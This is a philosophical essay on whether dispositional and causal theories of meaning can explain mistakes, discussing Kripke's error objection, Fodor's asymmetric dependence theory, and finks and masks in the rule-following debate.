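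Berg offers several cases. In one, a speaker mistakes Boghossian's cows for horses in fog, which Berg supposes is not a normal situation. Warren would say that "horse" still means what the speaker's dispositions in normal situations make it mean. Berg objects that this turns normal conditions back into ideal ones, which would make the account circular. This objection seems unfair. A glass wrapped in cotton wool is still disposed to break when unwrapped and struck, and a person standing in fog can still be disposed to call only horses "horse" in clear daylight. If her meaning consists in that disposition, she still means the same thing by "horse" in the fog.

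Berg's example of trees is more troubling. Hilary Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Imagine someone in this position who calls both kinds of tree "elm", even in good light, when sober, and however often she looks again. By Warren's test, her word means elm or beech. Yet she would tell us that elms and beeches are different trees and that "elm" is the name of only one of them. If someone else used the two names with no pattern at all, Warren would have to say that neither of her words means anything. Berg grants that the first result is not quite contradictory, but it is certainly odd.

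A dispositionalist could reply that these speakers are also disposed to defer to people who know about trees. Berg answers that the standard of correctness then comes from outside the speaker, and the theorist must still explain where the community gets it. Berg is right about this, although the disposition to defer is still the speaker's own. A larger problem is that deference can correct a speaker only if someone else knows better, and Boghossian's cow example shows that a whole community can share a mistake.

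False beliefs cause the same problem even when the speaker defers to no one. Neil may be sober and rested but sure that magpies look like currawongs. He will call currawongs "magpies" every time, and checking will not change his mind because he will rely on the same false belief. On Warren's account, his word "magpie" therefore means magpie or currawong.

The adder who never carries is in the same position. Warren can say that someone who fails to carry only when she is tired makes mistakes, but Kripke's example concerns someone who does so systematically. If she also fails to carry when she is alert, and rechecks her work by the same method, her general and stable disposition in normal situations is to give the values of ⊞. Warren's account then implies, like the simple one, that 28 is correct.

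Warren admits that speakers can make mistakes in normal situations, but he also holds that their dispositions in those situations fix what counts as correct. Generalizing from cases like these, Berg asks what makes them mistakes. Warren can answer that an occasional slip is a mistake because it conflicts with what the speaker says nearly every other time, but this answer doesn't work when the speaker makes the same mistake nearly every time.

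### An account without exceptions?

Arvid Båve thinks dispositionalists made their own task harder by accepting Kripke's formula for "+", which requires anyone who means addition to be disposed to get every sum right. Nobody would say that a person means prime by "prime" only if she can tell, for every number, whether it is prime, and Båve argues in *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* that the requirement for addition is no more plausible. He thinks meaning something by a word should consist in a disposition to do something so simple that people who understand the word don't get it wrong.

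Båve works this out for the concept of conjunction, which English speakers express with "and". In outline, a thinker has this concept if and only if she has some concept c such that, for any propositions p and q:

- if she considered inferring p, or inferring q, from "p c q" for a suitable length of time, and had no motivating reason against it, she would immediately infer it;
- if she considered inferring "p c q" from p and q for a suitable length of time, and had no motivating reason against it, she would immediately infer it.

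To consider an inference is roughly to have its premises and conclusion in mind, which a small child can do without any concept of inference. A motivating reason is something the thinker believes, and which leads her not to draw the conclusion, whether or not it is a good reason. A logician whose eccentric theory leads her to refuse to infer p from "p and q" has a motivating reason, so she still has the concept of conjunction. The same goes for somebody who finds the conclusion absurd and gives up the premise instead, or who thinks she is too drunk to reason. Båve holds that anyone sober enough to consider such an easy inference is probably sober enough to make it.

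That leaves failures with no psychological explanation, such as a neuron that does not fire when it should. To allow for these, Båve's final version requires that the two conditionals hold sufficiently often over a sufficiently long period. How often is vague, but Båve thinks that having a concept is vague in the same way. Requiring instead that the brain not malfunction would be trivial, because in this context a brain functions properly when the thinker makes the inferences in question.

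Critics of dispositionalism often list a few things that can stop a speaker from responding correctly and then add "and so on". Båve's paper challenges this habit by showing that, for one concept, the exceptions may fall into a few manageable groups.

It also suggests a good answer to Kripke's example. For "+", Båve mentions the inference that if there are m things of one kind and n of another, and nothing belongs to both kinds, then there are m + n things of the two kinds together. The adder who never carries may be ready to make this inference. Faced with 19 apples and 19 pears, she concludes that there are 19 + 19 pieces of fruit. If she then counts them and gets 38, her own dispositions give her a reason to reject 28, the sum she gets without carrying. Båve accepts that someone who mostly adds incorrectly may still have the concept of addition.

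But this answer relies on other words having their usual meanings. She has to mean 19 by "19", and to have counted the fruit, not "quounted" it. More generally, Båve explains having one concept in terms of propositions, inferences and beliefs. Some philosophers call this circular, and Båve fairly replies that the concept being explained does not appear in the explanation. But Kripke's sceptic doubts that any thought has a determinate content, including the thoughts used in the explanation. The condition that the thinker has no motivating reason against the inference is also the kind that Boghossian said a reductive theorist could not use, since it excludes all the interfering beliefs at once by describing them as beliefs that bear on the inference.

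The approach is also harder to extend to words for things we see. Båve suggests in a note that having the concept of a horse might consist in being ready to apply a concept to whatever looks a certain way, when one has no reason not to. But a cow on a dark night can look that way. Someone whose concept covered everything that looks like a horse would also meet this condition. That person would be right to apply their concept to the cow, while someone with the concept of a horse would be wrong, so something else would have to explain the difference.

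### A difficulty beyond the exceptions

Lane argues in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* that the debate about exceptions is a distraction. Lane accepts that dispositionalists face a dilemma. A speaker, Gertrude, may be disposed to give a number one too high, to roll her eyes at easy sums, or to sneeze whenever she hears "57". If the theorist includes these responses, his account implies that Gertrude does not mean addition, and if he excludes them because they are not the sum, his account is circular. But Lane thinks a theorist who escaped this dilemma would still have assumed too much.

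Any dispositional account treats different sounds as the same word, and Lane holds that speakers must already follow a rule for grouping them. Gertrude has to recognise which differences in sound matter. For example, "coupon" is one word with two pronunciations, but moving the stress in "produce" turns a noun into a verb.

To show that the speaker's recognition of a sign is needed, Lane imagines Martian scientists who group "+" with various other noises and treat them all as one sign. They find that humans regularly respond to this "sign" with sums. They would be wrong to conclude that we mean addition by it, because we do not regard those noises as the same sign.

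Lane rejects the reply that the theorist can group sounds by the physical features that cause Gertrude to respond as she does, just as we explain why sugar dissolves without supposing that it recognises water. Unlike a fragile vase that survives a fall, a pupil who writes the wrong figure has made a mistake, because she intended to write a different one. Lane holds that following a rule requires awareness of oneself as following it, which no merely causal property could supply.

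This weakens Lane's claim to have found a problem that comes before all the others. A vending machine sorts coins by type, whether worn or shiny, without following a rule, and a child's ear might sort sounds in the same way. To show that this sorting would not be enough, Lane has to appeal to the idea that a rule determines what a speaker should do, which is the subject of Kripke's normativity objection. Still, Lane's argument extends the error objection to signs. Someone who hears "fifty" as "fifteen" has misheard, and the theorist has to explain why that sound does not count as "fifteen" for her.

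### Mistakes that a speaker would correct

Dispositionalists can also appeal to how speakers respond to correction. If the adder who never carries is shown two heaps of 19 marbles and counts them together, she will probably withdraw her answer of 28. Somebody who meant ⊞ by "+" would see no conflict, since she never took 19 ⊞ 19 to be the number of marbles in the combined heap. The two speakers give the same answer to every sum, but they are disposed to respond differently to the count. Berg says that Johnson and Nado have proposed an account of this kind, on which someone means red by "red" if and only if, given all the relevant information, she would apply it to red things.

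Berg thinks that a disposition to correct oneself presupposes a meaning and cannot create one. If a speaker's word "cow" had always meant "horse or cow", learning what cows look like would give her no reason to take back calling a horse a "cow". This is a good objection to theorists who fix the speaker's meaning by her first responses and bring in her corrections afterwards. It is less effective against those who count her corrections from the start and say that she means "cow" partly because she would make them.

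A dispositionalist who appeals to corrections still has to say what makes a change of answer a correction. A bully could get a good adder to say that 19 + 19 is 28, and a misleading book could persuade an expert that a currawong is a magpie. The adder who never carries changes her mind because she learns something relevant, whereas the other two are pressured or misled. But whether someone has learned something relevant or been misled seems to depend on what their words and thoughts are about, so the circularity objection to optimal conditions applies to corrections too.

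The error objection is therefore weaker than Kripke supposed, but still serious. It refutes the simple account. Warren's conditions deal with drunkenness and occasional slips, but not with the systematic mistakes of alert people. The objection does not show that a speaker who makes such mistakes has the same dispositions as one who means something else, because the two may respond differently to correction. But dispositionalists have not yet explained, without relying on facts about content, which of those responses show that the earlier answer was wrong. This gap matters most to reductive theorists, since philosophers who take some facts about belief for granted, as Båve does, can give a reasonable account of many mistakes.

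## Can mistakes be identified by their dependence on correct uses?

Jerry Fodor proposed a way to identify mistakes without first describing conditions in which nobody makes them. A speaker who calls a cow "horse" at dusk does so only because she also calls horses "horse". But she would still call horses "horse" if cows never fooled her. In Fodor's view, this one-way dependence makes calling the cow "horse" a mistake. He published the idea in 1987 and refined it in 1990.

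### The crude causal theory and the disjunction problem

Fodor assumes that people think in mental symbols that work much like words. His theory of what these symbols mean improves on what he called the crude causal theory, which holds that a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Horses reliably cause the symbol "horse" in a person's mind, so "horse" means horse. The crude theory is a simple dispositional account because it equates what a symbol means with what would trigger it.

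Cows seen at dusk also cause people to use the word "horse", so if a word meant whatever caused its use, "horse" would mean horse-or-cow-at-dusk. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

A causal theorist might reply that cows cause "horse" too rarely to be a reliable cause of it. Robert Cummins answers in *Covariance II* that any cause counts as reliable if we describe the circumstances in enough detail. If a certain cow caused "horse" at a certain distance and in a certain light, a similar cow would presumably do so again in the same circumstances.

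Things that a symbol doesn't refer to can also cause it without any mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The crude theory implies that "dog" means dog-or-question-about-Fido. Appealing to optimal conditions would not help, because thinking about horses can lead someone to think about cows when nothing has gone wrong, as Boghossian explains in *Naturalizing Content*. Conditions in which only cows caused "cow" would have to exclude ordinary thinking as well as error. Fodor uses the term "robustness" for the fact that symbols keep their meanings even though many other things cause them.

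### Asymmetric dependence

One link depends asymmetrically on another if it would not exist without the other, but the other could exist without it. For example, shopkeepers accept forged banknotes only because they accept genuine ones, and they would accept genuine ones even if nobody had ever forged any.

Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, sets out the four conditions that Fodor reached in 1990. A symbol "X" means X if:

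1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. Xs have actually caused some "X"s;
3. whenever anything else, as such, causes "X"s, its doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs causing "X"s;
4. some things other than Xs actually cause "X"s.

The words "as such" are there because small horses, for example, cause "horse" by being horses, not by being small. The laws hold only when other things are equal. Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, points out that they are also unusual because each concerns a symbol in one person's mind and can be created or destroyed by learning or injury. Condition 3 is central to the theory, but Greenberg adds that Fodor never made up his mind about conditions 2 and 4, and gave up condition 2 in 1994.

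Suppose the speaker changes how she uses "horse", so that horses no longer cause her to say it. Cows at dusk will stop causing it too, since they did so only because she mistook them for horses. Suppose instead that she learns to recognise cows in poor light. Cows no longer cause her to say "horse", but horses still do. The link between cows and "horse" therefore depends asymmetrically on the link between horses and "horse".

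We also have to rule out the possibility that "horse" means horse-or-cow-at-dusk. Once the speaker has learned to recognise cows, it is no longer a law that horses and cows at dusk both cause "horse", but it is still a law that horses do. So the law about the combined category depends on the law about horses, not the other way round. If a symbol really did mean horse-or-cow, neither animal's causal link to it would depend on the other's.

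The dependence has to hold at a single time, regardless of how the speaker learned the symbol. Cummins imagines a tribe that needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. She would have no symbol for mice if she had not trained on shrews, but her symbol does not mean shrew. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions matter. Cummins finds this restriction ad hoc, though it seems reasonable for a theory of what someone means now.

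This account of error makes no reference to optimal conditions, so the theorist has to say only how a speaker's present dispositions depend on one another, not which light is good enough or which beliefs are harmless. It also allows mistakes to be common, whereas Warren's account requires them to be rare. A farmer with bad eyesight could mistake cows for horses more often than he recognised a horse, and his symbol would still mean horse. Neil, who calls every currawong a magpie, also seems to be mistaken on this account, since he would stop if he learned what currawongs look like but would still apply "magpie" to magpies.

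### Does the dependence run only one way?

Cummins considers someone who mistakes shrews for mice. Mice cause "mouse" by looking mousey, and shrews cause it because they look mousey too. Three different changes could break these links:

| Change | Do mice still cause "mouse"? | Do shrews still cause "mouse"? |
|---|---|---|
| Mousey looks stop causing "mouse" | No | No |
| Shrews stop looking mousey | Yes | No |
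| Mice stop looking mousey | No | Yes |

Fodor's account requires it to be true that shrews would not cause "mouse" if mice didn't, and false that mice would not cause it if shrews didn't. We get both results only if we break the mouse link with the change in the top row and the shrew link with the change in the middle row. If the mouse link broke instead because mice caught a disfiguring disease, as in the bottom row, shrews would still cause "mouse". Cummins admits he has no decisive answer to someone who simply writes the first two changes into the theory, but he doubts that the resulting theory would explain why "mouse" means mouse.

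Fodor defends the asymmetry by appealing to the speaker's intentions. Suppose she mistakes slow comets for stars. She intends to apply "star" only to stars, so if she learned to tell the two apart, she would keep applying it to stars and stop applying it to comets. She would do the opposite only if her intention also changed.

Greenberg answers that we can change the stars and leave her as she is. If clouds of dust hid their light, slow comets would still cause "star" but stars would not. Fodor cannot reply that she would learn to recognise dusty stars, because the dependence has to hold at a single time, the same rule that protects his theory from Broomhilda's case. He also cannot treat every such change as interference that leaves the law about stars in place. That law depends partly on the light that stars give off, so some change in the stars must be enough to remove it.

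Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, had already argued that Fodor fails to give conditions that are both sufficient for meaning and naturalistic. Greenberg's example is a case of robustness without asymmetry, since "star" has several causes and keeps its meaning, although its link to comets does not depend asymmetrically on its link to stars.

The same difficulty arises within the causal chain from a horse to "horse". A horse causes "horse" only by producing some pattern of stimulation in the speaker's eyes or ears. If horses came to look different, the old pattern would still cause "horse", but if the pattern stopped causing "horse", horses would stop causing it too. By Fodor's test, "horse" would then mean the pattern. Fodor replies that no single pattern is essential, since almost any glimpse or sound can make someone think of a horse if she has suitable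 beliefs. He adds that a basic symbol cannot mean an endless list of patterns. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if many patterns can each cause "horse", the links from those patterns to "horse" do not depend on the link from horses to "horse", so condition 3 still fails.

Fodor also argued more generally that, since he claimed only to give sufficient conditions for meaning, he could restrict himself to imagined cases in which they hold: "I get to stipulate the counterfactuals." Greenberg replies that this makes the problem of error too easy. Any theorist could stipulate that correct uses have some property that mistaken ones lack, but the hard part is to find a property that separates them in actual speakers.

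### Which possible situations count?

Ned Block pointed out that any string of letters could have had a different meaning. In a world where "cow" means tree, trees cause "cow" and cows do not, so trees don't seem to need cows in order to cause it. Mariano quotes Fodor's reply, which is that condition 3 holds other things being equal. To reach Block's world we have to break the link from cows and also add one from trees. Fodor therefore requires only the following:

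Some possible world in which only cows cause uses of "cow" is nearer to the actual world than any world in which other things cause them and cows do not.

A world is nearer the more it resembles ours. Hilary Putnam, in the Gifford Lectures' *A Theory of Reference*, complains that ordinary speakers have no idea how to judge such claims. If someone asked him what would happen if cats did not cause "cat", he would ask what situation they had in mind. He could answer if they said that "cat" referred to something else in that situation, but Fodor cannot assume facts about reference because he is trying to explain it.

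If we judge these cases anyway, some of them count against Fodor. People who pretend to be soldiers cause uses of "soldier". Putnam thinks that if they didn't, it would almost certainly be because "soldier" meant something else, in which case soldiers wouldn't cause its use either. The word's link to impostors and its link to soldiers would then depend on each other. Fodor could ask us to imagine people who always detect impostors, but Putnam considers that situation very remote from ours. The case is hard for Fodor because a good impostor copies whatever we use to recognise soldiers.

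Putnam also objects to Fodor's use of the word "cause". We say that a stuck valve caused a pressure cooker to explode, but not that the absence of holes elsewhere in the pot did, although both contributed. Which factor we call the cause depends on our interests, and to be interested in something we must already be able to think about it. If Fodor counted every contributing factor as a cause, he would have to include the past behaviour of English speakers. Cats would not cause uses of "cat" without that behaviour, but the behaviour would still influence how people used "cat" if the word meant something else. The theory would therefore imply that "cat" means the past behaviour of English speakers. This objection seems less damaging than the one about soldiers. Putnam accepts that it applies equally to talk of causes in geology, and Fodor would probably be satisfied if meaning were no more mysterious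 than geology.

### Do conditions free of error return?

Fodor's requirement refers to a world in which only cows cause "cow". Because nobody there applies "cow" to anything else, this looks like another version of optimal conditions. Boghossian argues that Fodor needs such a world. Suppose that horses, cows at dusk and painted mules all cause "horse", and that we could break the cow link or the mule link but never both at once. Then nothing would show that the other links depend on the horse link alone, rather than on the horse link combined with one of the others. Singling out horses therefore requires a world where only horses cause "horse".

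Fodor replied that his error-free worlds break the actual laws of psychology, whereas theorists who appeal to optimal conditions say that those conditions are possible under the actual laws. Boghossian grants this but thinks it makes no difference, because his argument from background beliefs applies to error-free situations of either kind. Fodor has a better answer to that argument than other theorists do. He doesn't have to list the beliefs that are missing from his error-free world, since he can describe it as the nearest world in which the symbol has only one cause, but he does have to show that this will be the right cause.

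Boghossian tests this with XYZ, an imaginary liquid that we would mistake for water. "Water" means H₂O, and XYZ is a different substance. According to Fodor, we could reach a world in which only H₂O causes uses of "water" just by making the two liquids distinguishable. To reach a world in which only XYZ does, we would also have to change our intention to use "water" for the same kind of stuff as our local samples.

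Boghossian replies that one liquid might be much easier to detect than the other. Suppose a tiny change in our noses would let us recognise XYZ by a foul smell, but we could detect H₂O infallibly only after large changes to ourselves and our surroundings. The XYZ-only world would then require only a tiny physical change and a change of intention, so in physical respects it may well be nearer than the H₂O-only world. Fodor could give extra weight to the change of intention, but a reductive theorist isn't entitled to rank worlds by what people intend.

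Greenberg reports that Fodor responded by comparing how much would have to change, other things being equal, to break each link without breaking the other. On Greenberg's reading, this means comparing corresponding changes, such as a smell that reveals XYZ and a smell that reveals H₂O. That might answer Boghossian, but it makes the problem with stars worse, because dust around the stars and dust around the comets are corresponding changes, and each breaks one link without breaking the other.

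Nearness is even harder to judge when neither candidate exists. *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory* (Uslu 2024) discusses Lynne Rudder Baker's example of a "shunicorn", a small horned zebra that looks just like a unicorn. A world where only unicorns cause the symbol "unicorn" seems no nearer than one where only shunicorns do. Uslu defends Fodor's answer that "unicorn" combines symbols for a horse and a horn, so the theory need only explain those simpler symbols. Boghossian sees no reason why every symbol for something nonexistent should be complex.

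### Electrodes and milk

Condition 3 applies to every cause of a symbol, but Adams and Aizawa objected that some causes have nothing to do with what the symbol means. If "cow" is a pattern of activity in certain neurons, then an electrode, a drug or a blow to the head could produce it, whether or not cows could. Uslu replies that these are only secondary causes, because they could not make someone think of a cow unless she already knew what it is like to see one. This may be true of how she acquired the symbol, but Fodor's condition concerns the present. Now that she has the symbol, the electrode would trigger it even if cows no longer did.

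Aytekin and Sayan raise a similar problem about milk, which makes people think of cows. A horse can cause "cow" because it resembles a cow, but milk does not resemble one, so it might go on causing "cow" even if cows no longer did. Uslu answers that milk and cows have a historical connection. Again, this seems to explain how milk came to cause "cow", but not why it would stop doing so if cows did.

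A more natural explanation is that milk makes us think of cows because we believe it comes from them, and "cow" is our symbol for cows. But this explains the dependence by what the symbol means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same objection from several critics, who ask why foxes should trigger a pattern of neurons only because dogs do. The obvious answer is that the pattern means dog and we sometimes mistake foxes for dogs, but a reductive theorist can't appeal to what the pattern means.

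Fodor accepted that speakers' intentions and policies produce these dependences. According to Greenberg, he suggested that meaning might nevertheless consist in the dependences, whatever produces them. This keeps intentions out of the definition, but the dependences could be only a sign of what the symbol means. If we can explain them only by referring to the symbol's meaning, we have no reason to think that they give the symbol that meaning.

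### From horses to "+"

Numbers do not cause anyone to say or think anything, so there is no law that the addition function causes "+". Causal theorists usually concede this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They claim to give only sufficient conditions for meaning, and leave logical and mathematical symbols to another theory, perhaps a conceptual-role theory. So Fodor's theory, as it stands, does not cover "+", Kripke's main example.

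A dispositionalist could still apply the idea of dependence to a speaker's methods of answering. The adder who never carries gets 28 for 19 + 19 when she works in columns, and 38 when she counts two combined heaps of marbles. Suppose she would abandon her column method if she stopped counting combined heaps, but would go on counting if she abandoned the column method. Her answer of 28 then depends on her counting, much as calling a cow "horse" depends on calling horses "horse", so the dispositionalist can treat it as a mistake. But some people learn the column method by rote and would keep using it even if they stopped counting heaps. If they never carried, we would still say they were adding badly, although their answers don't depend on counting.

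Asymmetric dependence does not help against quaddition. We can ask what would happen if cows stopped causing "horse" while horses still caused it, because horses and cows are different things. But the redefined quaddition agrees with addition on every pair of numbers within a speaker's reach. Her disposition to give the sum is therefore the same as her disposition to give the quum, and a disposition cannot depend asymmetrically on itself. Fodor would have to rely on his law about speakers with unlimited memory, and the sceptic can propose a similar law for quaddition.

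Ordinary things can also have counterparts that nobody could tell from them. Boghossian imagines a substance, ABC, that differs from water only in gravitational fields too strong for a human to survive. Since we could never respond to one without responding to the other, neither substance's link to "water" depends asymmetrically on the other's, yet "water" does not apply to ABC. Fodor introduced condition 2 for such cases. If ABC exists only on Pluto, it has never caused "water" in anyone, so it fails the condition. But Boghossian replies that traces of ABC could have been in our lakes all along, as an impurity. Fodor accepted that a speaker must be able to distinguish X from anything else that has actually caused "X"s, and thought this requirement harmless.

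The theory therefore doesn't meet the extensionality condition, even if mistakes always depend on correct uses and not the reverse. Its main advantage over Warren's account is that it allows for mistakes that an alert speaker makes every time, provided she could learn to avoid them.

Identifying mistakes by their dependence on correct uses does even less to meet the normativity condition. If "horse" means horse, it is incorrect to apply it to a cow, and this satisfies the weak version of the condition that Boghossian started from in 1989. But Boghossian also regards the normative character of meaning as a separate and serious problem for causal theories. A vending machine might accept a worthless metal disc only because it accepts coins of the same size and weight, and an engineer could adjust it to reject the disc and still take the coins. This dependence gives the machine no reason to reject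 the disc, although its owner may have one. Similarly, a speaker may call cows "horse" only because she calls horses "horse", but that does not explain why she should stop. Greenberg argues that theorists have to explain why a standard applies to the speaker at all, and that looking for dispositions to meet the standard is therefore a mistake.

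## Are mistakes cases in which a disposition is present but blocked?

Warren and Fodor accept that speakers have dispositions to give wrong answers, and look for a way to set those dispositions aside. C. B. Martin and John Heil question an earlier step in Kripke's argument, the inference from a speaker's wrong answer to the conclusion that she was not disposed to give the right one. They reply that she may have been disposed to give the right answer, but something prevented the disposition from manifesting.

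### Finks, masks and mimics

Kripke's step relies on the simple conditional analysis, according to which something has a disposition if and only if it would give the typical response if the stimulus occurred. Both directions of this biconditional have counterexamples.

In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis imagines a sorcerer who takes a liking to a fragile glass. He only watches the glass, but if anyone strikes it, he will at once cast a spell that makes it no longer fragile. Breaking takes a moment, and the spell stops the process partway. The glass would therefore not break if someone struck it, although it is fragile until someone does. The sorcerer is a fink, a factor that removes a disposition when its stimulus arrives, before the disposition can manifest. A fast circuit breaker is a non-magical fink. When someone touches a live wire, it cuts the current before enough has flowed to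 electrocute them.

Lewis calls the protected glass fragile because it came off a production line with many others exactly like it, and those are fragile. He holds that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning they belong to a thing itself and not to its surroundings. If so, two things that are exactly alike in themselves, and subject to the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. The sorcerer is part of the glass's surroundings, so his plans don't affect whether it is fragile now.

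A mask, or antidote, leaves a disposition in place but stops it from producing its usual effect. Arsenic is still poisonous when somebody swallows it with its antidote and survives. Lewis suspected that talk of masks was only one way of describing such cases, since we could say instead that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who takes it without the antidote. On either description, a person's survival doesn't show that what they swallowed was not poisonous.

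Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give an example that works in the opposite direction. An iron cooking pot is not fragile, but it would break if struck while a grenade with a sensitive detonator was attached to it. The grenade is a mimic because it produces the typical effect of a disposition the pot lacks. Martin described a similar case in which a machine makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, even though it is dead until then.

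Some philosophers keep the simple conditional analysis despite these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Gundersen say that a glass wrapped in packing material is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. This saves the analysis, but it implies that two intrinsically identical glasses, one wrapped and one not, can differ in whether they are disposed to break when struck. Most philosophers have instead looked for a more complicated analysis.

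### How Martin and Heil answer Kripke

In *Rules and powers*, Martin and Heil (1998) apply these counterexamples to rule-following. Suppose someone adds 189 and 277 and answers 456 instead of 466 because she forgets to carry the 1 from the right-hand column. As Handfield and Bird explain, Kripke's error objection uses both halves of the simple conditional analysis here. Since she answers 456 and not 466, the analysis implies that she was disposed to answer 456 and was not disposed to answer 466. On the simple dispositional account, she therefore means by "+" some function that gives 456, so she has made no mistake.

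Neither conclusion about her dispositions follows if the analysis is false. She may have had the disposition to answer 466 while something blocked it. Schlosser (2010), in *The metaphysics of rule-following*, describes Martin and Heil as holding that dispositions interact. On their view, a tendency to lose concentration interferes with the speaker's disposition to add, and together they produce the wrong answer.

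Martin and Heil can respond similarly to the finitude objection, saying that a speaker's short life and limited memory mask her disposition to add enormous numbers.

Handfield and Bird think the interfering factor can be either a fink or a mask, and the difference matters. A very long sum might overtax someone's brain so much that he loses his grasp of addition altogether, in which case the sum would be a fink. More often, a mistake leaves the person's grasp of the rule intact. If a loud noise makes him forget to carry, he is still following the same rule, and the noise is a mask.

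This limits the help available from Lewis's own replacement for the simple conditional analysis. With some simplification, Lewis proposed the following:

A thing is disposed to do M when S happens if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if S happened and the thing kept B for long enough, S and B would together cause it to do M.

The sorcerer's glass passes this test, because it would break if it kept its brittle structure. But a mask leaves any such property in place. The speaker who hears the loud noise keeps whatever in her brain normally leads her to carry, and she still answers 456. Martin treated dispositions as basic features of things, which we cannot define by what the things would do, so he did not offer a better analysis. He and Heil can still give a reductive account of meaning, because they can explain meaning in terms of dispositions without explaining dispositions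 in terms of anything else.

Rejecting the simple conditional analysis also helps the sceptic. If a speaker who answers 456 may have a blocked disposition to answer 466, then a speaker who answers 125 to 68 + 57 may have a blocked disposition to answer 5. The second case seems implausible, but Martin and Heil cannot reject it on the ground that she would answer 125, since they deny that what she would answer settles what she is disposed to answer. They need an independent reason to say that the first disposition is present and the second is not. Handfield and Bird similarly say that finks and masks only make Martin and Heil's reply possible. Someone still has to show that real mistakes are cases of finking or masking.

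### When the obstacle is part of the speaker

In the standard examples, the fink or mask is outside the thing that has the disposition, as the sorcerer is outside the glass. Loud noises fit this pattern, but many causes of error do not. Handfield and Bird imagine Saul adding 187 and 23 in perfect silence, with pencils, paper and coffee. He still forgets to carry, and the cause of the mistake is Saul himself. The same is true when he fails at mental arithmetic because the numbers are too long for him to hold in his head.

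Handfield and Bird then consider versions of the standard examples in which the obstacle is inside the object. Suppose the sorcerer instead enchants the glass in advance, so that the glass itself will lose its brittle structure as soon as anyone strikes it. It seems wrong to call this glass fragile. The brittle structure is still there, but the glass as a whole is no longer disposed to break.

Their example of lactose makes the same point without magic. Joon's body does not produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk, so milk makes him ill. When he mixes lactase into a milky drink he feels fine, but he is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks that disposition. Jim's body produces its own lactase, and he doesn't have the disposition at all. Nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant too but carries a mask around inside him.

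This second example may be persuasive partly because "lactose intolerant" nearly means "doesn't produce lactase". But the enchanted glass does not have this problem, and together the two examples make a plausible case that an obstacle within a thing removes the disposition instead of masking it.

Whether a disposition is present also depends on which object we are describing. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down. If a fail-safe mechanism would drop boron rods into the pile in time to prevent this, the uranium alone still has that disposition, but the whole system of uranium, rods and mechanism does not. Similarly, Saul's memory and attention are parts of Saul, so if they reliably stop him from giving a sum, it seems that Saul as a whole is not disposed to give it.

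In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield explains why intrinsic obstacles should have this effect. He thinks that when we call a thing fragile, we say something about its whole intrinsic state, not just the part we associate with breaking. He draws on Choi's test of whether some exact duplicate of the thing, under the same laws of nature, clearly has the disposition. The glass that the sorcerer merely watches passes the test, because the other glasses from the production line are clearly fragile. The enchanted glass fails because all its duplicates are enchanted too. Saul would also fail, because every exact duplicate of him has the same poor memory.

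Choi imagines a triangle made of strange material that would turn into a rectangle as soon as anyone began to count its corners, but is still a triangle now. Handfield concludes that a shape, unlike a disposition, can coexist with an intrinsic fink. He stresses that this is a point about which things we call dispositions, not about whether one physical process overpowers another.

If the point is only about terminology, Martin and Heil might give up the word "disposition" and say that meaning addition consists in whatever Saul keeps when he makes a mistake, much as the enchanted glass keeps its brittle structure. They often speak of "capacities", which seem to require less than dispositions, since a person can be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke. Handfield and Bird reply that capacities also have finks and masks, and that a creature bound to die before it finished adding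 two enormous numbers does not have the capacity to add them.

### Can dispositions have intrinsic masks after all?

Several philosophers reject the claim that intrinsic obstacles always remove a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and Lauren Ashwell among the critics. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle 2015) reports two of Clarke's examples. In one, a strong man acquires an intrinsic property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke thinks the man remains strong until he touches such an object. In the other, from Clarke's childhood, Clarke broke free of the defenders in a game of American football and ran for the goal, but dropped the ball before he got there. He was able to carry the ball to the goal, but his own tendency to drop it stopped him.

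Ashwell adds that if we deny that the disposition is present, an internal protective mechanism seems to have no function. The enchantment has to change the glass when someone strikes it, because otherwise the glass would break. Opponents can answer that the glass is not fragile now but would become fragile if it lost the enchantment.

Choi argues that Clarke's reasoning proves too much. Clarke says that his strong man is still strong because he keeps the muscles that make people strong. Aluminium also has the kind of structure that makes metals disposed to rust, but contact with air quickly gives it a protective skin of aluminium oxide that stops it from rusting. By Clarke's reasoning, aluminium would be disposed to rust, with the skin as a mask, and healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the sky, with their ability to fly as the mask.

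Fara distinguishes between temporary and permanent obstacles. Suppose lemons give someone a stomach ache unless she has just drunk milk. Fara says she is still disposed to get a stomach ache from lemons while the milk protects her. If a surgeon permanently altered her digestion so that lemons no longer hurt her, she would lose the disposition. Handfield and Bird are not sure that undigested milk is intrinsic to the person who drank it, since being inside something is not the same as being part of it. But they are willing to accept Fara's distinction, and it helps Martin and Heil account for some mistakes. If Saul gets a sum wrong because he is drunk, he can still have the disposition to add, because he will soon be sober. The distinction does not help with his inability to hold twenty-digit numbers in his head, which is permanent, or with poor concentration if he has always had it.

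However, time may not be what matters. Choi imagines a brick that regularly changes from a rectangular block into a ball and back. While it is a block, it is not disposed to roll down a hill, even though its shape is temporary. Fara's distinction would also make what somebody means today depend on how long an obstacle lasts, which is hard to believe. If two people forgot to carry for exactly the same reason, but one recovered within a week and the other never did, only the one who recovered would have been disposed to add during that week.

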